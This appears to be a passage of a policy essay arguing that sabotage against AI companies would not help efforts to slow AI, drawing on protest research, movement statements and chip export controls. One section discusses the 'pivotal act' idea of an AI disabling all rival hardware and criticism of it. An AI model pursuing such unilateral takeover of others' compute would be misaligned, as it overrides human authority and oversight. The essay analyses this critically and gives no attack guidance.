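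A rise of 3.3 points in a sample of that size is about 47 people. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, which supports a radical flank effect. But everyone in Britain could have heard about the protests, so the survey had no unexposed comparison group, and a UN climate summit took place at the same time. The survey also covered a protest that blocked roads, not sabotage.

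*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) followed the group for three years. Only 16% of the public had a favourable view of it, but 82% still agreed that climate change was an important issue. Support for a ban on new licences fell in mid-2023 and had recovered by February 2025. The researchers attribute the fall to the government's arguments about energy security. Part of their evidence is that only 17 of the 250 people in one survey could describe what Just Stop Oil wanted.

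A German study suggests that a radical flank effect can be brief and can divide people by politics. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) examined how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked traffic and vandalised property, changed attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. They used a language model to rate 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments, and checked a sample of the ratings against human ones.

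In the month after heavier coverage of Last Generation, news articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than the researchers' baseline predicted. Readers' comments were also more favourable at left-leaning outlets, but less favourable at right-leaning ones. The gains did not last in the longer-term analysis. People who comment on news articles are not typical of the public, so the result may not apply more widely.

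Disruption has sometimes helped a cause directly. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* found that Germans became more concerned after protests, with no significant evidence that confrontational ones backfired. Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, reports preliminary results from an experiment with 100 real British news articles. Reading one increased support for three environmental policies by 3%, from 47%, but reduced agreement with "I see myself as an environmentalist" by 5%, from 54%. Nobody knows whether the effect of one article lasts or builds up.

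Polls that ask people whether a protest tactic lowers their support may also overstate the harm to the cause. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of Americans said disruptive tactics lowered their support for climate action, and 13% said the tactics raised it. But reminding some participants of such protests did not shift their beliefs about climate change.

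### Riots, revolutions and votes

Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) is the best-known study of how violent protest affects elections. He found that American counties near nonviolent Black-led protests in the 1960s gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5% more of the vote. To estimate the effect of the 1968 riots, he compared places that had more and less rain that April, because rain keeps people off the streets but should have little other effect on how they vote in November. He estimated that the riots moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

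Commons Library's *Protest movements*, a guide for activists, cites Wasow when it recommends nonviolence. But the riots he studied involved looting, arson and deaths, often in the rioters' own neighbourhoods, so his finding may not apply to a secret attack on a company's equipment. Violence also does not always reduce support. After the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, conservatives in fairly liberal areas were more supportive of the movement's policies if their county had seen some violent protest alongside peaceful protest.

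Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 whole campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The nonviolent campaigns averaged roughly 200,000 active participants, about four times as many as the violent ones, and Chenoweth and Stephan consider this a main reason for their success. The USIP, an American peace institute, likewise says that nonviolent campaigns for the hardest political goals have succeeded about half the time.

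The dataset doesn't separate sabotage from other tactics. Verso Books' *Is sabotage a pipe dream* reports an objection by Andreas Malm, who defends sabotage in the climate movement, that several movements now remembered as nonviolent destroyed property or did worse, including the campaigns for women's suffrage in Britain and against apartheid in South Africa. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the dataset to claim that sabotage always fails. But his examples don't show that the destruction helped, because a movement can succeed despite some of its tactics.

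In a 2021 meta-analysis, Orazani and colleagues combined the results of experiments on violent and nonviolent movements. They counted roadblocks and occupations as nonviolent because these are not meant to harm opponents or their property. Sabotage is violent by that definition, but they did not report it separately from attacks on people.

Nonviolence increased support, with an effect size of 0.25. Violence had an effect of −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so it may not have reduced support compared with no protest. This suggests that much of what a movement loses through violence is the support a peaceful protest would have won.

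### Objections to the evidence

Publication bias could distort this evidence, because researchers and journal editors may prefer to conclude that violence fails, and studies with the opposite result may never appear. But journals have published results favourable to radicals. Orazani, Wohl and Leidner's *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence* found in experiments that outsiders accepted violence more readily from a movement that had tried nonviolence and failed. The studies that found gains for moderates also appeared in journals, while the large French experiment that found none is a preprint. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data, offers some protection. The French team preregistered its experiment, and Simpson and colleagues preregistered their second experiment with hypotheses in both directions.

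Another objection is that experiments don't capture intimidation. Participants have no reason to fear fictional activists, but a real violent group may frighten its opponents into silence. Chenoweth and Stephan's campaign data partly address this, because they counted victories won by any means, and violent campaigns won less often. Fear can also work against protesters. *Predictors of perceptions of human rights violations during the Chilean social outburst* cites an American finding from 2020 that people grew more afraid of protesters who delayed traffic, carried firearms, damaged property or assaulted people, and that this fear increased their support for police repression. A campaign may still intimidate a particular company, as happened to some of Huntingdon's suppliers.

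Sabotage might also be worth its unpopularity if it got people talking about a neglected issue. Activists interviewed for *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention*, a 2026 study of Black Lives Matter, worried that riots damaged the movement's image but still thought them necessary to get attention. Just Stop Oil's experience gives this argument some support. The number of British articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, after coverage of the group increased. The government was also making the licences a political issue, so the protests were not the only cause.

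However, when coverage of Just Stop Oil was heaviest, articles were mostly about its behaviour. Journalists also quoted its activists about half as often in June 2023 as in April 2022. The group got this attention mainly by disrupting traffic and public events, with little damage to property. So even if attention is worth some unpopularity, a movement may not need sabotage to get it.

Finally, lessons from revolutions may not apply to technology policy, because toppling a dictator requires soldiers to disobey orders, while restricting AI training requires legislators to vote for a law. For *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, Dahlum surveyed more than 5,000 people in 33 countries and found that they supported nonviolent movements much more than violent ones, mostly because they thought nonviolence was morally right. That reason could apply to any cause, but her study was about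 resistance to governments. *Do protests work*, a critical review, reports about 90% confidence that protests work in some contexts, but uncertainty about how far this generalises.

The experiments on climate and animal rights are closer to AI policy, because those movements also want new laws and changes in industry. But most people have had years to form opinions about climate change, and they may react differently to an issue they are still undecided about.

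### What this means for people who want AI slowed

Surveys about AI have mostly asked what people think of the technology, not what they think of protests against it. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 British adults in December 2025, found that the public was worried about AI and wanted it controlled. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals, men and women, recorded their reactions to messages about AI risk. A case for safety guardrails appealed to all of them. Engagious is a consultancy and focus groups are small, so this shows that such a message can appeal across party lines, but not how many people it would persuade.

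In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They note that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, and report that politicising it reduces people's potential to mobilise. Their experiment did not test protest tactics, but if support for the AI slowdown movement is broad and not yet strongly felt, the movement has a good reason to avoid anything that would divide people by party.

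It is unclear whether sabotage would divide public opinion along political lines. The American experiments found the same radical flank effect among Republicans and Democrats, while the German comments diverged by political leaning. The German case is probably the better guide to a real campaign, because newspapers and politicians had time to interpret events for their audiences.

People may interpret property damage very differently depending on who does it. Berglund and colleagues found that Britain's *Daily Mail*, which often called Just Stop Oil's members "eco-zealots", was much kinder to people who destroyed cameras used to charge drivers of polluting cars, and quoted members of the public who called them heroes. People who damaged AI hardware might get similar sympathy from those who already hate AI companies, but that sympathy would not necessarily extend to the movement's other aims.

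PauseAI and similar groups are also easier to confuse with saboteurs than Friends of the Earth was with Just Stop Oil. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for half a century, and half the public already supported it. Most people know little about PauseAI and may not know that Stop AI is a separate group with different rules. In the calculation above, moderates lose support when more than a quarter of the public makes that kind of mistake. AI companies and their political allies would have a strong incentive to encourage this confusion.

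The movement could reduce the confusion by condemning sabotage at once, as its main groups did after the attack on Sam Altman's home. Condemnation might even produce the small gain in support that some experiments found. But that possible gain is a poor reason to welcome sabotage, because it is uncertain and the public may still not distinguish the movement from the saboteurs.

Officials and experts might react differently from the public, and none of these studies sampled either group. A minister might prefer to negotiate with a moderate group once a radical one appeared, or might refuse to act for fear of seeming to reward criminals. British politics offers some evidence for both. A Conservative minister called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because it shared the group's position on licences, yet Labour kept its ban on new licences after it came to power.

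Sabotage is probably riskier for relations with experts. The movement relies on AI researchers to explain the danger, and many of them work at the companies saboteurs would target, or with people who do. A researcher who signs an open letter already takes some professional risk, and would take more if colleagues associated the cause with attacks on their workplace. A contrast effect would have to be large to make up for losing even a few prominent scientists.

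A movement that uses sabotage can lose activists as well as allies. Gunderson and Charles, who studied property destruction as a climate tactic, argue that only the most committed activists would consider it, and that these activists can contribute much less from prison. PauseAI has little money, so it must depend heavily on such committed volunteers.

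## How do people who want AI slowed argue about sabotage?

Most people who want AI slowed reject sabotage. Some say it would be wrong even if it worked, while others say it would gain very little time or make AI more dangerous. Many of their arguments are about attacks on people and apply less well to damaging hardware. The best-developed defences of property destruction come from writers concerned with other causes.

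### The critics' challenge

Applied to sabotage, the critics' taunt that sincere believers would already be attacking AI companies runs like this:

1. If companies keep developing AI, it will probably kill everyone.
2. People may do anything that makes such a disaster less likely, including commit crimes.
3. Sabotage would make it less likely.
4. Nothing lawful would work as well.
5. Therefore, anyone who believes premise 1 should favour sabotage.

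Critics usually reject premise 1 because they find the conclusion absurd. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answered them in an essay in April 2026, after the attack on Sam Altman's home. He called their reasoning an appeal to consequences, arguing that whether AI is dangerous depends on how AI works, not on what frightened people might do about it.

Other critics argue that if campaigners really believed what they say, they would turn to sabotage. Yudkowsky compares today's campaigners to people in the 1940s who feared that every country would get nuclear weapons. Those people spent years building a system of international controls, and didn't attack mining companies to prove they were worried. One reader objected that the controls came only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, so controls on AI may also require a disaster first. That objection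 is a reason to doubt that a treaty will come in time, but it doesn't show that campaigners are insincere.

Some protesters have also accepted severe hardship without damaging anything. Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking OpenAI's door. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, refused food for 30 days outside Anthropic's office, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

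People in the movement generally accept premise 1 and reject at least one of the others:

| Premise | Reply |
|---|---|
| 2. People may do anything that lowers the risk | Violence is wrong even when it works |
| 3. Sabotage would lower the risk | It would bring a short delay at most, or provoke reactions that raise the risk |
| 4. Nothing lawful would work as well | A worldwide ban is hard to achieve, but easier than sabotage on a scale that would matter |

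### Is "it would not work" the wrong first answer?

Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about whether violence would work. This made some readers uneasy, and they asked whether he would favour terrorism if it were practical. He said no and referred them to an older essay, where he argues that people easily convince themselves that a harmful act serves the greater good, so they should distrust that conclusion even if they can't find the mistake.

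In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the moral objection first and writes that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". PauseAI has taken the same position.

The order of the arguments matters because an argument about results is only as reliable as its prediction. Someone who hears only that violence fails may look for a violent plan that would succeed, while a moral rule against violence gives them no reason to look for one.

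A flat condemnation won't persuade someone who already thinks the stakes outweigh ordinary morality. Some people in the movement say that such a person needs a serious answer about consequences, and that the usual answers are too dismissive. Yudkowsky, for instance, wrote that killing puppies does not cure a child's cancer, however desperate the parent is. Several readers disliked the comparison because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas AI companies build AI. A desperate person would notice the difference and might stop listening.

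Mowshowitz and PauseAI mainly condemn violence against people. Breaking a machine doesn't in itself injure anyone, so a moral objection to it has to rest on something else, such as the danger to bystanders, the owner's rights or the harm to people who depend on the machine. These objections are serious but easier to outweigh than the objection to hurting people. Most people, for example, would forgive someone who broke a window to rescue a child from a fire.

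### Malm and Delmas on breaking the law for a cause

The climate movement had faced a similar challenge. In 2007 the British writer John Lanchester remarked that it was strange that climate activists had not turned to terrorism, given how strongly they felt. Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar who argued for property destruction in a 2021 book, calls this "Lanchester's paradox" and concludes that the movement has been too restrained.

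He argues that fossil fuels are already killing people, and that their owners have kept investing despite decades of peaceful appeals. He accepts that property destruction is a kind of violence, but considers it far less serious than violence against people, which he rules out. He distinguishes the luxury emissions of the rich from those that poor people need to live. He thinks activists could not shut down the industry themselves, but could make investment riskier and push governments to act. He admits that badly chosen acts could turn the public against the movement.

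Malm's case is harder to make for AI. Climate damage grows with each tonne of carbon dioxide, so preventing some emissions does some lasting good even if the rest continue, but delaying a dangerous AI system by a week only postpones the danger. Climate activists can also point to harm that scientists have measured, whereas extinction from AI is a forecast that experts dispute. And the climate movement had been lobbying for decades when Malm wrote, while PauseAI dates only from 2023.

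Candice Delmas, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues more generally in a 2018 book on the duty to resist injustice that "uncivil" disobedience can be justified. Such disobedience may be secret, evasive, offensive or forceful. Philosophers have usually defended only civil disobedience by people who respect the legal system.

She begins with the reasons people normally give for obeying the law, such as fairness, justice and the duty to help those in danger. She argues that when a government allows serious injustice, the same reasons can require people to disobey. She sets limits on how they may do so, including respect for other people's lives and bodily safety.

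The duty to help people in danger is the most relevant to AI. If a company were about to cause a disaster that the law permitted, that duty might justify some lawbreaking. But it applies only to acts with a reasonable chance of rescuing someone. Delmas's argument therefore supports a limited version of premise 2 but not premise 3, which must be proved separately.

Saboteurs who act in secret also have a harder time explaining themselves than open protesters do. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that Kaufmyn used the attention from her jailing to appeal to the heads of AI companies. A saboteur who stays anonymous to avoid arrest cannot answer questions or show remorse, and other people may decide for themselves what the motive was.

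### Why Yudkowsky wants a worldwide law

Yudkowsky mainly denies premise 3. He thinks superintelligence could kill everyone wherever a company built it, so a ban would help only if it held everywhere.

He thinks the way a dangerous product is regulated should depend on whom it can harm. If it endangers only customers who know the risk, he would normally leave the decision to them and the company. If it harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, each city or country can choose its own rules. If it can kill people on the other side of the world, it requires a treaty. He made this point to politicians who were proposing a national halt to new data centres. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and he thinks his advice may have played a part.

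Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not prevent 5% of the deaths. The delay would be less than 5%, since the speed of research does not change in proportion to the number of researchers.

He adds that executives, researchers and companies are replaceable. If one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips it had been planning to use. This argument is persuasive for people and companies but does little to show that chips are replaceable, since he says AI companies are short of them. The argument against sabotaging hardware depends more on how fast the industry adds compute. At current growth rates, losing a twentieth of the world's AI compute would cause a delay of at most 20 days.

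Even a short delay might help if governments were close to agreeing on a treaty. One forum commenter made this argument about cyber attacks, and another replied that a very successful attack might gain a week but would set diplomacy back by years. A rough calculation shows how little backlash it would take to cancel the benefit. Suppose the movement has five years to win a treaty, with the same small chance of success each month. A delay of 20 days would extend the available time by

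20 days / 5 years ≈ 1.1%.

The benefit would disappear if sabotage made success in any given month about 1% less likely, for example by lowering the chance from 1% to 0.99%. A much longer delay could still be beneficial despite a larger backlash, but no protest group is likely to achieve such a delay.

### Lawful force and private force

Yudkowsky accepts some use of force by states to enforce a treaty on AI. The treaty he wants would confine the specialised chips used for large AI models to a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. If a country defied it and diplomacy failed, he would accept a conventional military strike on the illegal data centre. Some opponents say this makes him an advocate of bombing. He replies that they have invented quotations and ignored the difference between a state enforcing a treaty and a person attacking a building.

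For Yudkowsky, lawful force differs from private violence because people can predict and avoid it. Someone who learns the rules and follows them is normally safe, because the force comes from a short list of authorities, such as a city or a national government. Private attackers each choose their own rules, and nobody can find out who they all are or what they all want. Yudkowsky grants that laws can be unjust, but thinks people are still better off if they can stay safe by obeying them.

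One reader objected that governments can be capricious too, so predictable force and state force are not always the same. The reader argued that when the English Parliament went to war with Charles I, its claim to legitimacy came from respecting rules the king was breaking, not from being part of the state.

A group of saboteurs could also try to meet Yudkowsky's test by announcing which activities it would punish. Companies could then predict the threat, but they could avoid it only by obeying people nobody had chosen. Another group might make the opposite demand the next day. The distinction between government force and sabotage is most convincing where courts restrain the government and campaigners can still change the law, and weaker where the government punishes people arbitrarily.

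### How violence could backfire

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay written before the attack on Altman's home, argues that violence would increase the danger from AI. It first argues that violence would fail because states and companies are much stronger than campaigners, AI development is spread across several continents, and both profit and national security drive it. Most of its other predictions are about how people would react. The table groups these predictions and compares them with what happened in other cases.

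| Who would react | Predicted reactions | Evidence from other cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | They rush development, end outside audits, and treat worried employees as a threat | Anthropic monitors activists, but no attack is known to have sped up AI |
| Governments | Security agencies take over decisions, officials avoid campaigners, and China ends cooperation | Britain banned Palestine Action, and the FBI put some nonviolent protesters on a watchlist |
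| The public and the media | They see the whole movement as extremist and the debate as a crime story | Most experiments found less support for the group responsible, and some for its cause |
| Banks and online services | They refuse to work with safety groups | Companies have dropped controversial clients, but usually because of pressure on the companies themselves |
| AI researchers | Cautious people leave the field, and leaders who like secrecy and conflict gain power | No direct evidence |

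The essay also warns that opponents could stage an attack and blame the movement, and that damage to data centres could disrupt hospitals and emergency services. There is no evidence of staged attacks on AI companies. Harm to bystanders is much more plausible, since the Berlin blackouts left tens of thousands of households without power.

The essay lists more than a dozen mechanisms, but many would follow if people came to associate AI safety with violence. Officials, banks and researchers would then all have the same reason to keep away. The predictions would probably come true or fail together, so listing many of them adds little to the case.

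The essay's most doubtful prediction is that sabotage would make companies speed up. It argues that frightened leaders would seek safety through technological superiority. Some might, but others might spend more on guards or become more willing to accept a pause that also bound their competitors.

The essay's last argument addresses people who think they have nothing to lose. In its example, an act that raises the chance of extinction from 98% to 99% halves the chance of survival, from 2% to 1%. However pessimistic someone is, they still have a reason to avoid making things worse.

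### Objections to the backfire argument

One reader of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* asked why it assumed that attackers would target researchers instead of infrastructure. This is a good objection to several of its predictions, since damage to hardware would create no martyrs and would probably frighten company leaders less than an attempt on their lives. It does little to answer the predictions about governments, because Britain banned Palestine Action mainly over serious damage to property.

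The same reader doubted that state power would decide the outcome, since small, scattered cells can be hard for a large state to defeat. The Volcano Group has long avoided arrest in Germany, which partly supports this, but avoiding arrest is much easier than stopping an industry.

The reader's third objection was that any violence would probably come from a separate faction that wanted to set itself apart, and that mainstream climate activism has suffered little from its most radical wing. Opinion studies partly support this, because moderate groups sometimes become slightly more popular when a radical one appears. But a fairly small number of arsons and similar acts made "ecoterrorist" a familiar word, even though most environmentalists never damaged anything.

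Another reader pointed out that people who support terrorism are unlikely to post corrections, so mistakes in an argument against it may go unnoticed. The essay's writer agreed and said that two AI systems had checked the essay for errors. One of them suggested setting out the best case for violence, but the writer declined, fearing that someone would quote it out of context. The omission is understandable, but it may make the essay less persuasive to the few readers who most need persuading.

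### Could a larger campaign work?

Someone who accepts that isolated attacks are useless might still think a large enough campaign could make a difference. People in the movement have answered that organising such a campaign would be harder than winning a worldwide ban, a claim that contradicts premise 4.

A campaign on that scale would need thousands of people to keep a secret. Suppose 5,000 people were involved and each had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling someone. The chance that nobody talked would be

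0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

Campaigners for a ban don't need secrecy, since they want as many people as possible to know their plans. They can also make progress in stages. A national reporting rule might lead to a licensing law and then to an agreement between two countries. Violence that fell short of its goal, by contrast, would mostly alert its opponents.

This comparison shows that a ban is the more realistic of two very difficult projects. A ban may still be unlikely, because governments would have to give up economic and military advantages and trust one another's inspections. Even so, a person choosing how to spend their time only needs to know which option is better.

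### Critch on plans to disable the world's chips

Some people have imagined that a single company could build a safe and very powerful AI first, then use it to destroy or disable every other AI developer's hardware, which no protest group could do. Researchers call such a decisive intervention a "pivotal act". In 2022, Yudkowsky gave the example of destroying all the world's GPUs to show roughly how much power such an act would take, but said he was not recommending it.

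Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, criticised these plans the same year. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported them, and others whose jokes were hard to tell from real proposals. He said the leading AI companies did not seem to hold this view.

Critch agreed with the plan's supporters that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that somebody would eventually build an unsafe system if the world allowed it. He denied that the first developer would therefore have to stop everyone else by force. He argued that long before the developer could do so, it would probably have surprising new abilities to show influential outsiders, who could then help introduce regulation.

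He also thought that merely planning a pivotal act would do harm:

- Other organisations would distrust the company and refuse to work with it.
- Its own staff would start to distrust one another as the company grew.
- Rival developers would fear for their property and safety, and would race harder to avoid losing.
- Employees would feel pressure to use a powerful system quickly, before anyone could stop them.

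Critch thinks humanity should be able to disable computers in an emergency, such as an AI escaping human control, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to do it. His view is close to Yudkowsky's on private force, since both think it matters who acts and with what authority.

Unlike an ordinary attack, the pivotal act would by assumption stop dangerous AI everywhere. Someone who objects to sabotage only because it wouldn't work would therefore have no obvious reason to oppose the pivotal act. Critch's objections would still apply, because they concern how the plan would affect trust and competition long before anyone carried it out.

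One reader argued that the more technical power a group has, the less political power it needs, and vice versa, though any real group would need some of both. A protest group has little technical power, so it depends almost entirely on persuading other people.

### Stop AI's break with Sam Kirchner

In November 2025, Stop AI had to apply its rule on nonviolence to one of its founders, Sam Kirchner, who had often publicly committed himself to nonviolence. At a planning meeting, he disagreed with other members about the wording of a message for a demonstration, and left. Matthew Hall, whom the group had elected as leader a few weeks earlier, says Kirchner came to him that evening and demanded access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner allegedly punched him several times in the head.

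Hall says Kirchner was apologetic the next day but frustrated by the movement's slow progress. Hall recalls him saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members say they then called the police, but nothing came of it.

*OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quotes the group's public statement that Kirchner "betrayed our core values". Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* includes the rest of the statement, which says that Kirchner accepted responsibility and that members did not think he had a weapon or posed an immediate threat. They warned the AI companies after finding his home unlocked and empty on 21 November.

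Accounts differ on how serious the danger was. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, but Goldman reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. No attack followed, and a journalist could not reach Kirchner. He was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026. At a press conference that day, she spoke to him through a livestream camera, said the group was worried about him, and asked him to get in touch.

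PauseAI, which counts property damage as violence, also disavowed Kirchner. Stop AI continued its blockades, but Hall said it would try to offer a more hopeful message. The quarrel with Kirchner had partly been about how frightening its message should be.

Small groups have difficulty cutting all ties with their founders. Stop AI says it removed Reichstadter as well as Kirchner in 2025. But Gazetteer SF described Reichstadter as still affiliated in 2026, and he spoke at the press conference before Kaufmyn's hearing.

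### Statements after the attack on Altman's home

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the April 2026 attack and said that the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years. None openly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as normally happens after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

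Stop AI said Moreno-Gama had joined its online forum months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When someone told him it would, he stopped posting. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers say he was having an acute mental health crisis and did not want to hurt anyone, according to Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026).

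People outside the movement were often less critical of the attack. Transformer found social media users praising the attacker and offering to pay bail, while people who worked on AI safety quickly condemned the violence. Yudkowsky noticed that some supporters of faster AI development were goading campaigners to become violent. He told young activists to treat this as a warning, because opponents would not encourage violence unless they expected to gain from it. Some of the taunts may have been simple mockery, but a violent response could still help those opponents.

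PauseAI argues that organised protest makes violence less likely, because without peaceful groups frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that her group gives people an alternative to violence. Transformer adds that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. Critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt think the groups' warnings make violence more likely.

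The cases of Kirchner and Moreno-Gama provide some evidence for each side. Kirchner had helped found a nonviolent group, and its activities did not keep him committed to nonviolence. But his fellow activists, who shared his fears about AI, called the police. Moreno-Gama learned the rules of both groups through their public forums and then allegedly attacked someone anyway. Neither group could know how many other worried people had joined a march instead.

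## Would sabotage help or hinder lawful limits on AI hardware?

Sabotage would probably make lawful limits on AI hardware harder to win, although the evidence is indirect. Governments can limit chips because a few companies make them and know who buys them, and attacks would give everyone involved a reason to share less of that information. Lawful opposition, driven mostly by worries about electricity, water and land, has stopped far more data centre construction than sabotage has.

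### Counting, licensing, tracking and inspecting

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than software or data. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, which can't be copied the way files can. Officials can measure computing power. And a few companies dominate several steps in making chips.

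Lawful control can therefore proceed in four steps:

1. Chip companies report how many accelerators they make and who buys them.
2. Governments require a licence for some sales.
3. Owners prove that the chips have stayed where the licence allows.
4. Under a treaty, inspectors from other countries check the chips and how their owners use them.

The United States already licenses many exports and is starting to require tracking. No country has agreed to the fourth step.

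Licensing rules need a unit of measurement. US rules use "total processing performance", which is

trillions of operations a second × bits in each number processed.

An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. A US rule announced in November 2026 requires a licence when a foreign data centre rents a Chinese company more than 12 million units, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. That is the equivalent of

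12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s.

With that many, a training run of 10²⁵ calculations, the size PauseAI wants to restrict, would take just over a year.

### Export controls in late 2026

The November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk of diversion to China (The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*). Shipments to American companies' data centres there are exempt if exporters report them.

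Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that he expected "delays of months" for new projects. A protest group could not plausibly delay AI for that long by damaging chips, but the curbs delay only some buyers in a few countries. Fabs keep making chips, which companies elsewhere can buy. Export controls mainly determine who gets chips, and the present ones are meant to keep the United States ahead of China. A general limit, meant to slow AI everywhere, would have a different aim but need the same sales records and licences.

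Congress was close to passing three more laws in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that companies would also have to tell the government if they suspected diversion.

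One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies. A computer at a known place sends the chip a signal and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond in optical fibre, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds / 2.

If a computer in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Beijing. A slow answer proves less, because networks add delays.

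The chip industry's trade association said in March 2026 that the act's tracking requirements were "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software, which makes the technical objection hard to defend.

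The act would still fall well short of what the AI slowdown movement wants. It does not require a "kill switch" that could disable a chip remotely, as a supporter of the act notes in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the government would have up to a year to impose the tracking requirement, and that the act allows periodic audits, whereas nuclear inspectors would insist on surprise visits. Rehman claims no legal experience but quotes the bill on both points.

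### A treaty with inspections

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty that includes all four steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give each country 120 days to find its large clusters of AI chips, register them and move them into declared facilities. Inspectors would visit the sites, check the records and accompany officials when chips were moved. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

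The 2025 draft cites older arms agreements as precedents. In 1922 the main naval powers gave one another lists of their largest warships. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange the locations of their declared strategic weapons.

Inspectors would have to balance the books:

missing chips = chips made − chips declared − chips lost or scrapped.

The world's data centres hold about 20 million AI chips, so a 1% error in these records would leave 200,000 unaccounted for. That many H100s could finish a run of 10²⁵ calculations in less than two days. A treaty therefore needs nearly complete records, and destroying chips would make the records less reliable unless inspectors could examine the remains.

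### Would attacks push chips out of sight?

Opponents of sabotage fear that companies and governments would respond by dispersing production, hiding facilities and treating chips as military assets. Some evidence supports each of these fears.

Governments have often reacted to a supply shock by looking for more suppliers or building up stocks. After the 1973 oil embargo, importing countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed to hold emergency reserves. Japan invested in foreign sources of rare earths after China restricted exports in 2010. The chip shortage that began in 2020 was one reason the United States, Europe and Japan decided to subsidise new fabs.

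All of these shocks were far larger than a protest group could cause. New fabs abroad wouldn't necessarily weaken oversight, since TSMC can report its American output as easily as its Taiwanese output. Spreading production across more countries would mainly make it harder to agree on limits. If a limit required the agreement of three governments, each with an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of getting all three would be about 51% (0.8³). With six governments, it would be about 26%. Real governments influence one another, so the chance might fall less steeply.

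Lawful limits can cause dispersal too. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts. He fears a repeat with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 300,000 a year earlier. He opposes the new bills, and China wanted its own chip industry anyway. Still, the objection that sabotage encourages dispersal applies in part to export controls.

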